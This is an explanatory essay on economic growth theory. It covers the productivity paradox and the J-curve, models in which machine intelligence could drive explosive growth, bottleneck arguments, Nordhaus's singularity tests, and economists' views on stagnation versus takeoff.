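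Mismeasurement creates a false slowdown only if the share of output that statisticians miss grows. If they always overlook 10 per cent of output, they still get the growth rate right. To hide 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, the share they overlook would have to rise from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent in a decade. It probably did rise somewhat, since free websites replaced maps and encyclopaedias that people used to buy. But, as Gordon had argued, earlier statistics missed a great deal too. Brynjolfsson, who has developed an alternative to GDP that tries to count free goods, told Krugman he had come to think that mismeasurement might not even be the biggest part of the explanation.

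Another possible explanation for the paradox is that a small number of companies could be keeping the benefits of new technology. This isn't enough by itself, because average productivity includes those companies' output. Companies would also have to be wasting resources fighting over the gains. There was some sign of this in two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, targeting online advertisements and automated share trading, where one company's gain was often another's loss. Gordon had made the same complaint about big data. The gap between the most productive companies and the rest had also widened, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no proof that the waste was large enough to cancel out the benefits. To explain the paradox, the waste, like mismeasurement, would also have to have grown much worse since 2004.

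Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred the explanation that new technology spreads slowly and companies adapt to it even more slowly. Computers did not reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 per cent, until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. A company that installed a large software system typically spent several times as much on training and new procedures as on the hardware and software. In a 2003 study, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the benefits of companies' computer investments kept growing for about seven years.

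Online shopping spread even more slowly. People already saw its potential in the late 1990s, but it made up only 0.2 per cent of American retail sales in 1999 and was still approaching 10 per cent almost two decades later. Sellers had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and customers had to change their habits. Over that period, warehouse stores and supercentres changed retailing more than the internet did.

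Of the four explanations, only this one allows both the technologists and the statisticians to be right. That is part of its appeal, but the evidence for it comes from electricity and computers. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of David's work, argues that several of the supposedly competing explanations describe effects of the same transition. The J-curve is an example, because it shows how slow implementation can cause mismeasurement.

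### How the J-curve works

Reorganising a company uses working hours but produces nothing that statisticians count as output. Productivity therefore appears to fall while the company is reorganising and to jump once it has finished. A graph of this looks like the letter J, a comparison that Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit to Lawrence Summers.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys new software, and for two years ten of the workers spend all their time redesigning procedures and retraining their colleagues. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and everyone produces 5 per cent more than before.

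| Year | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker | Output per worker if reorganisation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 and after | 0 | $10.5m | $105,000 | $105,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year and rises by almost 17 per cent in the third, but the company is never less productive. In each of the first two years it produces $9 million of goods and $1 million of improvements to how it works. If it spent the same $2 million on building a new workshop, statisticians would count the workshop as investment and record no fall.

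The later figures overstate productivity instead. The new way of working is an asset that cost $2 million. If assets normally have to earn 15 per cent a year to cover their cost and wear, $300,000 of the extra $500,000 is an ordinary return. Only the remaining $200,000, or 2 per cent of output, is a gain in efficiency. Because the asset appears in nobody's accounts, statisticians attribute the whole 5 per cent to TFP.

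For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues expressed the error in a formula:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (hidden capital's income share × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment's share of output × growth of hidden investment)

Hidden investment grows quickly at first, so the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off or shrinks while the economy is still using what it built, so the first term is larger and measured growth is too high. The error disappears once the hidden investment and the stock it built both stop growing.

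The formula also limits how much of a long slowdown the J-curve can explain. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. In the example, recorded productivity stopped falling in the second year, although ten workers were still reorganising. To hide 1.5 percentage points of growth every year for a decade, hidden investment would have to keep rising, by a total of at least 15 per cent of output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a much smaller example. Companies spent about $80 billion on driverless vehicles between 2014 and 2017 with almost nothing to sell, and the researchers calculated that this would lower measured productivity by at most 0.1 per cent a year.

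Total hidden investment could be far larger than that. Earlier research had found that each dollar of a company's computer equipment was associated with about $10 of stock-market value, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this as a sign that companies had built up valuable skills and procedures around their computers. They thought AI could require hidden assets on a similar scale. But share prices also rise when a company gains market power or investors become too enthusiastic, so they are an uncertain measure of reorganisation. The J-curve probably explains some of the slowdown after 2004, but most of the optimistic case depends on simple delay, with the main benefits still to come.

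### What could prove the optimists wrong

A theory that predicts weak figures at first is hard to refute, because strong growth would confirm it and slow growth could mean that companies were still reorganising. Solow made a similar complaint about Cohen and Zysman in 1987.

The comparison with electricity doesn't remove the problem, because people choose electricity and computers as examples knowing that they eventually raised productivity. A disappointing technology would also have little effect on productivity in its early years. Economists could therefore infer little from weak growth in 2017 about whether a boom was starting or the technology would disappoint.

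Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that if productivity growth never recovered, optimists would have to "mark their beliefs to market", as an investor writes down a bad investment, but the paper gave no deadline. In 2020, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that the claim that today's young technologies will eventually transform productivity is "difficult to falsify" for the next few decades. Brynjolfsson has since set himself a deadline by betting Gordon that productivity growth in the 2020s would beat official projections.

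Evidence from individual companies could test the theory sooner. If it is right, companies that adopt AI and reorganise around it should eventually become more productive than those that only buy the software. The benefits of computers peaked after about seven years. If the companies that reorganised around AI still had no advantage after a similar period, that would be strong evidence against the theory, whatever happened to national productivity.

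A more literal version of the historical comparison has already failed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues overlaid American productivity since 1970 on the record from 1890 to 1940, matching 1995 to 1915. Both periods began with about 25 slow years, followed by a fast decade (1915–24 and 1995–2004) and another slowdown. In the earlier period, growth then recovered to 2.7 per cent a year between 1933 and 1940. The matching years are 2013 to 2020, but productivity growth stayed weak through most of the 2010s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had said that the earlier recovery didn't guarantee a new one, so this doesn't refute their theory, but it does show that the resemblance between the two graphs can't be used to predict when growth will recover.

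### A boom like earlier ones

On the delayed-payoff view, growth would return to the rates of earlier booms, which is far short of a takeoff. The surge of the 1920s looks more dramatic than the computer boom only because it was concentrated in factories. TFP rose by 76 per cent over the decade in manufacturing, but by about 22 per cent, or 2 per cent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method of counting replaceable workers shows that a takeoff would require far more labour saving than a boom. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.3 per cent a year, raising growth for a decade to 2.8 per cent, the rate of the computer boom, would require technology that let the private sector produce the same output with about 17 million fewer workers, out of 122 million. This is roughly five times the combined savings from driverless vehicles and automated call centres.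 Raising growth to 10 per cent over the same period would require producing that output with almost 70 million fewer workers, more than half of the total.

The J-curve doesn't lead to a takeoff either. The company in the example becomes 5 per cent more productive and then stops improving until it finds something else to change. If many companies do this over the same ten or fifteen years, the national growth rate rises for that period and then falls back, as it did after 2004. A new wave of inventions can start the process again, but nothing in the theory implies that each wave will be larger than the last.

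The optimists sometimes suggested that AI might be different. Brynjolfsson wrote in his 2015 slides that machine intelligence "may be our ultimate invention", and the 2020 brief called AI's potential to speed up scientific research perhaps its most exciting feature. Neither source included an estimate of the growth rate this would produce.

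## Models in which machine intelligence makes growth accelerate

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues mostly treated AI as another general-purpose technology. A smaller group of researchers asked what would happen if machines could do nearly everything workers do and companies could build more of those machines whenever they wanted. Using fairly standard growth equations, they found that output could then grow by 30 per cent a year or more.

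### Hanson's growth modes and his model of computers

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, adjusted DeLong's estimates of world output and fitted curves to two million years of them. He found three periods of roughly steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. He reported that world output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times as fast as in the period before. The industrial economy has doubled about every 16 years. If a fourth period followed the same pattern, output would double about every two months.

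Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century. He had just two transitions to generalise from, and estimates of prehistoric output depend heavily on guesses about population. An early projection from this work gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years, but that date has passed without the shift.

He then built a model of how it could happen, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He had announced a first version, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on an internet mailing list in September 1998. Output depends on general technology, labour, computers and all other capital, and it grows at this rate:

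growth of output = (growth of general technology + labour's share × population growth + computers' share × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − other capital's share − computers' share)

The shares measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson used 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. He assumed that general technology improved by 1 per cent a year, the population grew by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halved every two years, a continuously compounded fall of about 35 per cent a year. The formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, close to the world's actual rate.

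If computers could do any job, labour's share of 0.25 would pass to them, raising their share to 0.27 and reducing the denominator of the fraction from 0.48 to 0.23. Output would grow by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. Wages would fall along with the price of the computers that do the same work, although people who own capital could still become much richer. If people kept a share of 0.05 because customers liked human service, output would still double every 27 months.

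Hanson's takeoff depends entirely on computer prices. If they stopped falling, the formula would give 4.3 per cent growth after machines had taken over, the same as before. The model doesn't explain why prices should keep halving once computers make up more than a quarter of the economy's inputs. Another version, in which technology improves with experience, is implausibly sensitive to labour's share. Cutting that share from 0.25 to 0.241 reduces the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Hanson kept to the more cautious version.

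### Capital that can replace workers

Hanson assumed that doubling every input would less than double output. Other researchers dropped this assumption, and in their models growth can take off even if technology does not improve.

Ordinary capital has diminishing returns because people have to use it. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. At first they make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use them. In a typical growth model with a fixed workforce, doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 23 per cent. Each round of investment therefore produces less extra output to reinvest, and growth fades unless technology improves.

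AI could replace both the laptop and the person using it. If machines can do every task, output is simply:

Y = A × K

K is the stock of machines and A is how much each unit produces in a year. Doubling the machines doubles output. If the economy reinvests a fraction s of its output and machines don't wear out, the stock's annual growth rate is s × A, which doesn't decline as machines accumulate. An economy that reinvests 30 per cent of its output and gets a dollar of output a year from every three dollars of machines grows by 10 per cent a year.

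For growth to reach 30 per cent a year, machine workers have to be cheap. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, estimated how cheap. They started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Hardware to match that would cost about $15,000 at the prices of the time. If software could use that computing power as well as a brain does, and a machine worker was as productive as an average American, an economy that saved 20 per cent of its income could grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any improvement in technology. Rich Western countries have often saved that much. If a third of the machines wore out every year, the required saving rate would be roughly 40 per cent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

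The estimate of how many operations the brain needs is very uncertain. If the true number is ten times higher, a machine worker would cost $150,000. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that growth this fast would be unlikely at that price. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate at which they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

A bigger problem is that Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the calculation, though they mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. By their formula, adding one robot per worker would raise the required saving rate from 20 per cent to 83 per cent, which no country could manage. Many jobs need no robot, a robot can work three shifts, and mass production would lower its price. But the result is much stronger for an economy of office workers than for one that also has to build houses and care for the sick.

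### Machines that do research

Capital that replaces workers can make growth fast, but growth explodes only if A keeps rising as well. The idea production function that Bloom and colleagues used shows when this could happen:

growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If machines do the research, S no longer depends on the population and can grow with technology or with the whole economy.

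Suppose first that research effort grows only in proportion to A, as it would if a fixed stock of computers did research with software that improved as fast as technology in general. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1−β). Growth explodes if β is below 1 and stays constant if β is exactly 1. If β is about 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated for the American economy, every doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to a quarter. An AI that only improved its own software would face the same shortage of ideas as human researchers, unless β were much lower for software than for the economy as a whole.

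The outcome changes completely if accumulating capital does all the production and all the research. Suppose that research takes a fixed share of output:

1. Output is A × K, and K grows at the rate sA.
2. Research effort therefore grows at the growth rate of A plus sA.
3. The growth rate of A rises by that amount and falls by β times the growth rate of A, because ideas get harder to find.
4. In the long run, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A, so it must itself rise at the growth rate of A.
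5. Setting the two equal gives a growth rate of sA/β.

A now grows faster as it gets larger, whatever the value of β. In the earlier example, where sA is 10 per cent, a β of 3 gives technology growth of 3.3 per cent a year and output growth of 13.3 per cent. A doubles in 15 years, then in seven and a half, then in less than four, and the equation breaks down after 30 years. Raising β to 6 would only postpone the breakdown to 60 years. Scarce ideas can delay it but can't prevent it, because the economy builds researchers faster than ideas become scarce.

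Machines would not necessarily have to do everything. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled AI as the latest stage of a long process in which capital takes over more and more tasks. They proved that growth can explode with some tasks still in human hands, provided tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily. In the notation used here, the condition is:

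share of research tasks automated > β × share of production tasks not automated

With a β of 3, automating a little over three-quarters of the tasks in both research and production would be enough to make growth accelerate. Philip Trammell later found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one. Erdil and Besiroglu use a related condition for an economy in which machines do everything. They find that growth explodes if doubling all the machines raises output by about 60 per cent or more, so output doesn't have to double.

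The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* makes the common criticism that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a "knife edge", because even slightly diminishing returns to capital would eventually bring growth back to normal. This is correct when investment is the only source of growth, but when machines also do the research, better technology can make up for the diminishing returns. The forecast then doesn't depend on one parameter having exactly the right value, though scarce land, energy or human labour could still prevent the explosion.

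Mainstream growth theory contains all the parts of this argument, though the assumption about machines is unusual. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys many models that combine these parts in different ways.

### Davidson's argument from history

Davidson argued that something like this feedback had already happened. He wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know whether economics gave any reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year.

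By Davidson's figures, world growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output made people better off without increasing their number. Income per head at the technological frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate since.

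AI could restore the feedback loop, since an economy can spend extra output on building more AI systems. Davidson therefore rejects the objection that 30 per cent growth is too far outside experience. People who made the same objection in 1400 or 1800 would have been wrong, though the growth rate then took centuries to rise tenfold.

Some evidence supports the link between population and ideas. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions isolated from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their ranking by population at that date exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. But five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have been ahead because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Many economists also think growth rose once, around the industrial revolution, rather than continuously.

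Curves fitted to the long-run history of world output make poor forecasts. David Roodman, in an essay for Coefficient Giving, credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. Roodman's own curve implies that world output becomes infinite by 2047. Davidson points out that the underlying model assumes more output still leads to more people, and that growth since 1960 has been much slower than the model predicts. He trusts such models only if machines can replace workers, so the history shows how growth could explode but can't be used to predict when it would.

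### Bottlenecks

The case for an explosion is weakest if some essential tasks remain hard to automate. William Baumol noticed a similar problem in the 1960s: industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, and spending shifts towards industries with slower productivity growth. Farming, for example, went from employing most people to employing hardly any. Because of this Baumol effect, growth depends more and more on whatever is hardest to improve.

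A simple example shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose that output needs two equally weighted tasks, such as designing products and making them, and combines them as a harmonic mean:

output = 2 ÷ (1/productivity in design + 1/productivity in making)

Design and production both start at 1, so output is 1. The table shows what happens when AI improves only design. The last column uses a geometric mean instead, in which good designs can more easily make up for slow production.

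| Productivity in design | Output, harmonic mean | Output, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With the harmonic mean, infinitely productive designers only double output. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a plentiful input can replace a scarce one. It is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the geometric mean. Below 1, essential human tasks limit how far output can rise. At 1, enough automation can produce explosive growth, as in the three-quarters example. Above 1, a large enough stock of machines can replace people altogether.

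The example assumes that the designers do nothing once AI has replaced them. If they help with making things, the amount of work done on that task doubles too, and output quadruples. Erdil and Besiroglu use this effect to argue that bottlenecks are less restrictive than they look. With the same elasticity of 0.5, and unlimited machine work on every automated task, output rises by a factor of 1/f², where f is the fraction of tasks that people still do. When people do only a tenth of the tasks, output is 100 times as high. Growth would average 26 per cent a year if it took 20 years to reach that point, but less than 5 per cent if it took a century.

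"Unlimited" is a strong assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, compared with billions of real ones. If machines never supplied more than ten times the present amount of work on each task, even complete automation would raise output only tenfold. Their elasticity range of 0.45 to 0.87 comes from studies of capital and labour as a whole, so it may not apply to the last few tasks that machines can't do.

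Aghion and colleagues show that near-total automation is compatible with ordinary growth. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at about 2 per cent. Workers keep around two-thirds of national income even as their share of tasks approaches zero, because the remaining tasks become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper.

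The two results are consistent because growth in both depends on how fast f shrinks. At an elasticity of 0.5, steady growth of 2 per cent requires machines to take over about 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth of 30 per cent would require about 12 per cent a year, so the human share would halve roughly every five years. The economy would also have to invest enough to build the machines. Automation has gone on for two centuries without a takeoff, as one would expect at the slower pace.

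Research has bottlenecks too, and these matter more because they block the feedback to technology. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for patients to recover, even if an AI designed it. Suppose research is half thinking and half running experiments, combined as a harmonic mean. Unlimited AI thinking then doubles research effort, or quadruples it if the people it replaces start running experiments. With a β of 3, even the quadrupling would eventually raise the level of technology by only 59 per cent. That would be very valuable, but it wouldn't permanently change the growth rate.

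Aghion and colleagues add that some limits would remain even if machines did everything. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics have kept power stations to modest gains in efficiency. If useful discoveries are running out, a superintelligent researcher may search faster, but "it would not change what is in the pond". They also suggest that companies might stop paying for human research if rivals replaced each invention almost immediately. But they don't estimate the growth rate at which any of these limits would bind, so their arguments can rule out infinite growth but not growth of 30 per cent.

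Regulation could also be a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since the economic and military rewards would tempt at least some countries to go ahead. They point out that Britain tried to ban the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers evaded the rules and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. Davidson argues that a single large country without restrictions would be enough for explosive growth. He thinks there is a less than even chance that some bottleneck would prevent growth from reaching 30 per cent, but says he had spent very little time on the question.

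### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, revised from a 2015 draft), William Nordhaus looked for signs that a takeoff was approaching. He divided the economy into information and everything else, and argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. In one simulation, he set this elasticity at 1.25 and let the productivity of capital improve by 10 per cent a year while the number of workers stayed the same. Growth looked normal for decades, then rose sharply after about 70 years. Wages eventually grew by 200 per cent a year, even though workers' share of income shrank towards zero. As the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes.

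Nordhaus first tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving products. He compared prices and spending in 89 categories since 1929 and found a slight shift away from them, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was a partial exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell. Even a strong shift towards fast-improving products could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industries, so the more important tests concern production.

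| What should happen before a takeoff | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | About 1, and not reliably above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 before growth takes off |
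| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from information technology show up in other industries | No broad rise in their productivity growth | Negative |

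For the two positive results, Nordhaus extended the trend until the share reached 80 per cent, the level at which growth passed 20 per cent a year in his simulation. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In 2021 he published a version with some changes to the tests in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. According to a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the published version, wage growth should also have been speeding up but was slowing, and capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly.

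These results are good evidence that no takeoff had begun by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because extending the trends assumes that machines will keep replacing workers at the past pace. In Hanson's simplest model, growth stays at 4.3 per cent until computers become cheap enough to compete with people for ordinary jobs, then changes abruptly. Nordhaus's tests would show almost no sign of this the year before it happened. Hanson also modelled a more gradual transition, in which machines could still go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. Davidson accepted the lack of early signs as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would arrive within about 20 years of his report, but not to rule it out later.

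The elasticity test has a similar weakness. It measures how well past machines replaced workers, and machines such as tractors and spreadsheets needed people to operate them. Nordhaus noted that the elasticity need not stay constant. If AI could do a whole job by itself, the old estimates would no longer apply to that job.

### What separates stagnation from explosion

The idea production function can produce either future. With a β of 3 and a slowly growing population, technology barely improves if people do all the research, but growth can explode if machines do all the research and all the production. Several measurable things decide which outcome is closer:

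- How much of research still needs people? If trials, experiments or approvals have to wait for them, faster machine thinking soon stops helping. The most useful evidence is how long whole research projects take, since AI could speed up individual steps without shortening the project.
- How fast is the share of tasks left to people shrinking? The difference between losing 1 per cent of them a year and losing 12 per cent is roughly the difference between ordinary growth and a takeoff.
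- How easily can the economy manage without the remaining human tasks? If they are real bottlenecks, pay for them should rise and labour should keep a large share of income. If machines can work around them, labour's share should fall towards zero.
- What does a machine worker cost, including its body and its energy? Cheap software is not enough if the economy runs short of robots, chips or electricity.
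- How large is β? It matters a great deal while people still do some of the work, because it sets how much automation an explosion requires. At a β of 1, automating half of research and half of production would be on the borderline, compared with three-quarters at a β of 3.

Researchers who accept the same equations can reasonably disagree about how likely explosive growth is. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that figure. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 per cent, combining a chance of over 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of over a third that it would then cause explosive growth. If such AI didn't arrive, he expected growth to slow as the number of new researchers fell.

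## Why the stagnation view had more standing in the profession

Economists in the 2010s took forecasts of slow growth far more seriously than forecasts of a takeoff, but they did not necessarily agree with Gordon. In 2014 the University of Chicago put a claim much like his to a panel of 45 economists at leading American universities, and only three supported it.

Members of the panel, then known as the IGM panel, vote on a statement and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In the Clark Center's *Innovation and Growth* poll, the statement expressed the pessimistic view that future innovations worldwide "will not be transformational enough" to keep income per head in the United States and western Europe growing as fast over the next century as over the past 150 years.

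| Answer | Economists | Share of votes, weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 3 | 7% |
| Uncertain | 22 | 59% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 14 | 33% |
| No opinion | 6 | – |

The comments suggest even less support for Gordon's reasoning. David Autor of MIT agreed with the statement, but only because he thought the past 150 years had set a "ridiculously high bar". His colleague Abhijit Banerjee disagreed because he thought the bar was low, since growth had averaged only 1.7 or 1.8 per cent a year, which might not require transformative inventions. Daron Acemoglu, also at MIT, thought "uncertain" was the right answer but voted "disagree" to make the point that the idea of inventions running out had little basis. Nordhaus was uncertain because he considered fundamental inventions unpredictable. Nancy Stokey of Chicago wrote that neither theory nor evidence could inform the question.

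The poll is weaker evidence against Gordon's forecast than against his theory, because he forecast 25 to 40 years ahead, while the statement covered a century. An economist could expect slow growth until 2050 and still disagree with the statement. The poll also doesn't measure support for a takeoff, since someone who expected 2 per cent growth and someone who expected 30 per cent would both have voted "disagree".

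Conference organisers treated stagnation as an open question too. Gordon debated Mokyr at a Paris conference in September 2014 and subtitled his slides "The Fifth Debate". Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Innovation Panel Low Economic Growth Not The New Normal For Long* (2015) describes a similar split between optimists and pessimists at the World Intellectual Property Organization. At a Cato Institute event on American growth, Gordon, Brynjolfsson and Stephen Oliner of the American Enterprise Institute sat on a panel called "Stagnation, Singularity, or Something in Between?", according to Equitable Growth's *Cato Institute Conference*. The panel's title mentioned the singularity, but the best-known optimist on it was Brynjolfsson, whose theory of delayed payoffs implies a boom rather than a takeoff.

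### Slow growth in official forecasts

Official forecasters moved closer to Gordon's numbers. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the economic projections behind the federal budget, cut its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth from 1.8 per cent a year in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2017. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson noted the change in their paper on the modern productivity paradox. If people work the same hours, the cut lowers projected output after ten years by about 3 per cent.

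In 2016 John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that the "new normal" for American GDP growth was between 1.5 and 1.75 per cent a year. The population was growing by about 0.7 per cent a year, so he was predicting growth of roughly 1 per cent per head. Gordon's forecast was 0.9 per cent.

Fernald based this figure mainly on an ageing population and stalled education, two of Gordon's headwinds. Apart from those effects, he assumed productivity would grow at about its usual pace since 1973. An economist could accept Fernald's estimate and still reject Gordon's view that recent inventions such as the internet matter less than older ones such as indoor plumbing.

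Cato Institute's *Reviving Economic Growth* also predicted that growth would remain sluggish, after more than a century of American GDP per head growing by around 2 per cent a year, though its title implies that the slowdown was not inevitable. By the middle of the decade, forecasters broadly agreed that growth would stay slow but not on why, and the gloomiest theory gained some standing from forecasts that didn't rely on it.

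### What economists thought of a takeoff

Hardly any economists predicted a takeoff. Davidson summarised the most comprehensive expert survey he could find on growth up to 2100. On average, the experts expected world income per head to grow by 2.1 per cent a year, and all of them thought it 90 per cent likely that average growth would be below 5 per cent. These forecasts imply that even a late takeoff is unlikely, because seventy years of 2 per cent growth followed by ten years of 30 per cent averages about 5 per cent.

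These experts may not have been thinking about AI. The organisers showed them growth rates for 1900–2000, but not the much longer record of growth accelerating, and mentioned no technology that might speed growth up. They also didn't ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10 per cent likely. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey is good evidence of what they assumed when nobody raised AI, but it can't show what they would have concluded after studying the arguments.

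The reviews of Davidson's 2021 report are more useful for that, because the reviewers had read the case for explosive growth. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, praised the report's balance but thought 30 per cent growth "very unlikely". He declined to give a probability.

Jones rejected Davidson's argument that growth could rise tenfold again because it had already risen from 0.3 to 3 per cent. He replied that the multiple depends on a guess about ancient growth. If growth started at 0.03 per cent, it rose a hundredfold, and if it started at zero, the increase was infinite. By Davidson's logic, almost any future growth rate would have a precedent. In Jones's view, history firmly shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

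Davidson accepted that the multiple was sensitive to the starting point, but repeated that the same caution would have misled economists in earlier centuries. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks 30 per cent growth is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

Jones also found growth of 30 per cent a year hard to picture. Income per head would rise about 700-fold in 25 years (he rounded this up to 1,000), while American income per head is now only about 100 times the minimum people need to survive. Companies would have to replace almost all their equipment every few years, and the owners of the old equipment would lobby governments to stop them. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) illustrates the speed with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times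 the pace.

But Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. He pointed out that self-driving cars could replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. To raise productivity in transport by 30 per cent a year, someone would have to keep inventing faster ways to travel. Similarly, he noted that the number of calculations a dollar buys had grown by more than 30 per cent a year for decades, but economic growth had not sped up.

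Davidson answered that income could rise enormously without new kinds of infrastructure. Some people already spend more than $1 million a year, about 100 times average world income. If AI let everyone live like them within 18 years, the world economy would grow by about 30 per cent a year. This example is not very convincing, because people who spend that much tend to have large houses and travel a lot, so giving everyone that life would take an immense amount of building. His other example is more convincing. AI systems with expert knowledge of medicine, law or teaching could serve everyone at once through devices people already own. Davidson conceded that such services would become a smaller part of the economy as they became plentiful, but he thought output could rise a great deal first.

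Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, questioned whether GDP would register a takeoff. GDP counts what people consume and what they invest in, such as a new data centre. It does not separately count the electricity and maintenance that AI systems use, because statisticians treat these as intermediate goods. Korinek imagined humans on one island and AIs on another, trading with each other. The AI island's economy almost doubles every year, but the humans buy only a few of its services and pay more and more for energy, so human GDP grows modestly. One of his central scenarios was a takeoff alongside relative stagnation in the human economy, though he too gave no probability.

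Another reviewer, an economist asked to suppose that AI could replace people in every task, put the chance of explosive growth at about zero for output and perhaps 20 per cent for productivity. The two estimates differ because people might use their wealth to work much less, or spend it on things they would not want machines to speed up, such as restaurant meals and handmade clothes.

A probability of zero was too low, given what the reviewer conceded when Davidson pressed the point. Billions of people are still poor and could consume far more before they had enough, and demand for better health may have no limit. Another reviewer thought a few decades of explosive growth conceivable. So the economists who examined the case closely were mostly sceptical, but for different reasons and to widely varying degrees.

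Davidson himself considered slow growth more likely than explosive growth. In an appendix, he put the chance of explosive growth before 2100 at about 30 per cent and the chance that income per head would grow by less than 1.5 per cent a year at about 40 per cent. The 10 per cent he gave for explosive growth in his summary was a minimum. He warned that on another day he might have put the chance of explosive growth as low as 15 per cent or as high as 60.

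### Why so few economists worked on takeoff models

The best-documented reason is that economists treated steady growth as normal. American GDP per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, despite wars, depressions and several waves of invention. In *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk, one participant argued that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world, yet nobody could pick them out on a chart of American growth.

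Economists built this steadiness into their forecasting models. Davidson examined papers that project world output to 2100 and found that most assumed technology would advance at a constant rate. These papers took the size of the future workforce from outside sources, often the United Nations' population projections. In such a model, long-run income per head grows at the rate the modeller assumes for technology, so the model cannot produce a takeoff unless the modeller assumes one.

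Steady past growth was a reasonable starting point, but economists had grounds to question it. Growth has been less steady in England and western Europe than in the United States. Bloom and colleagues also found that steady growth had needed ever more researchers, which suggested that it might not last.

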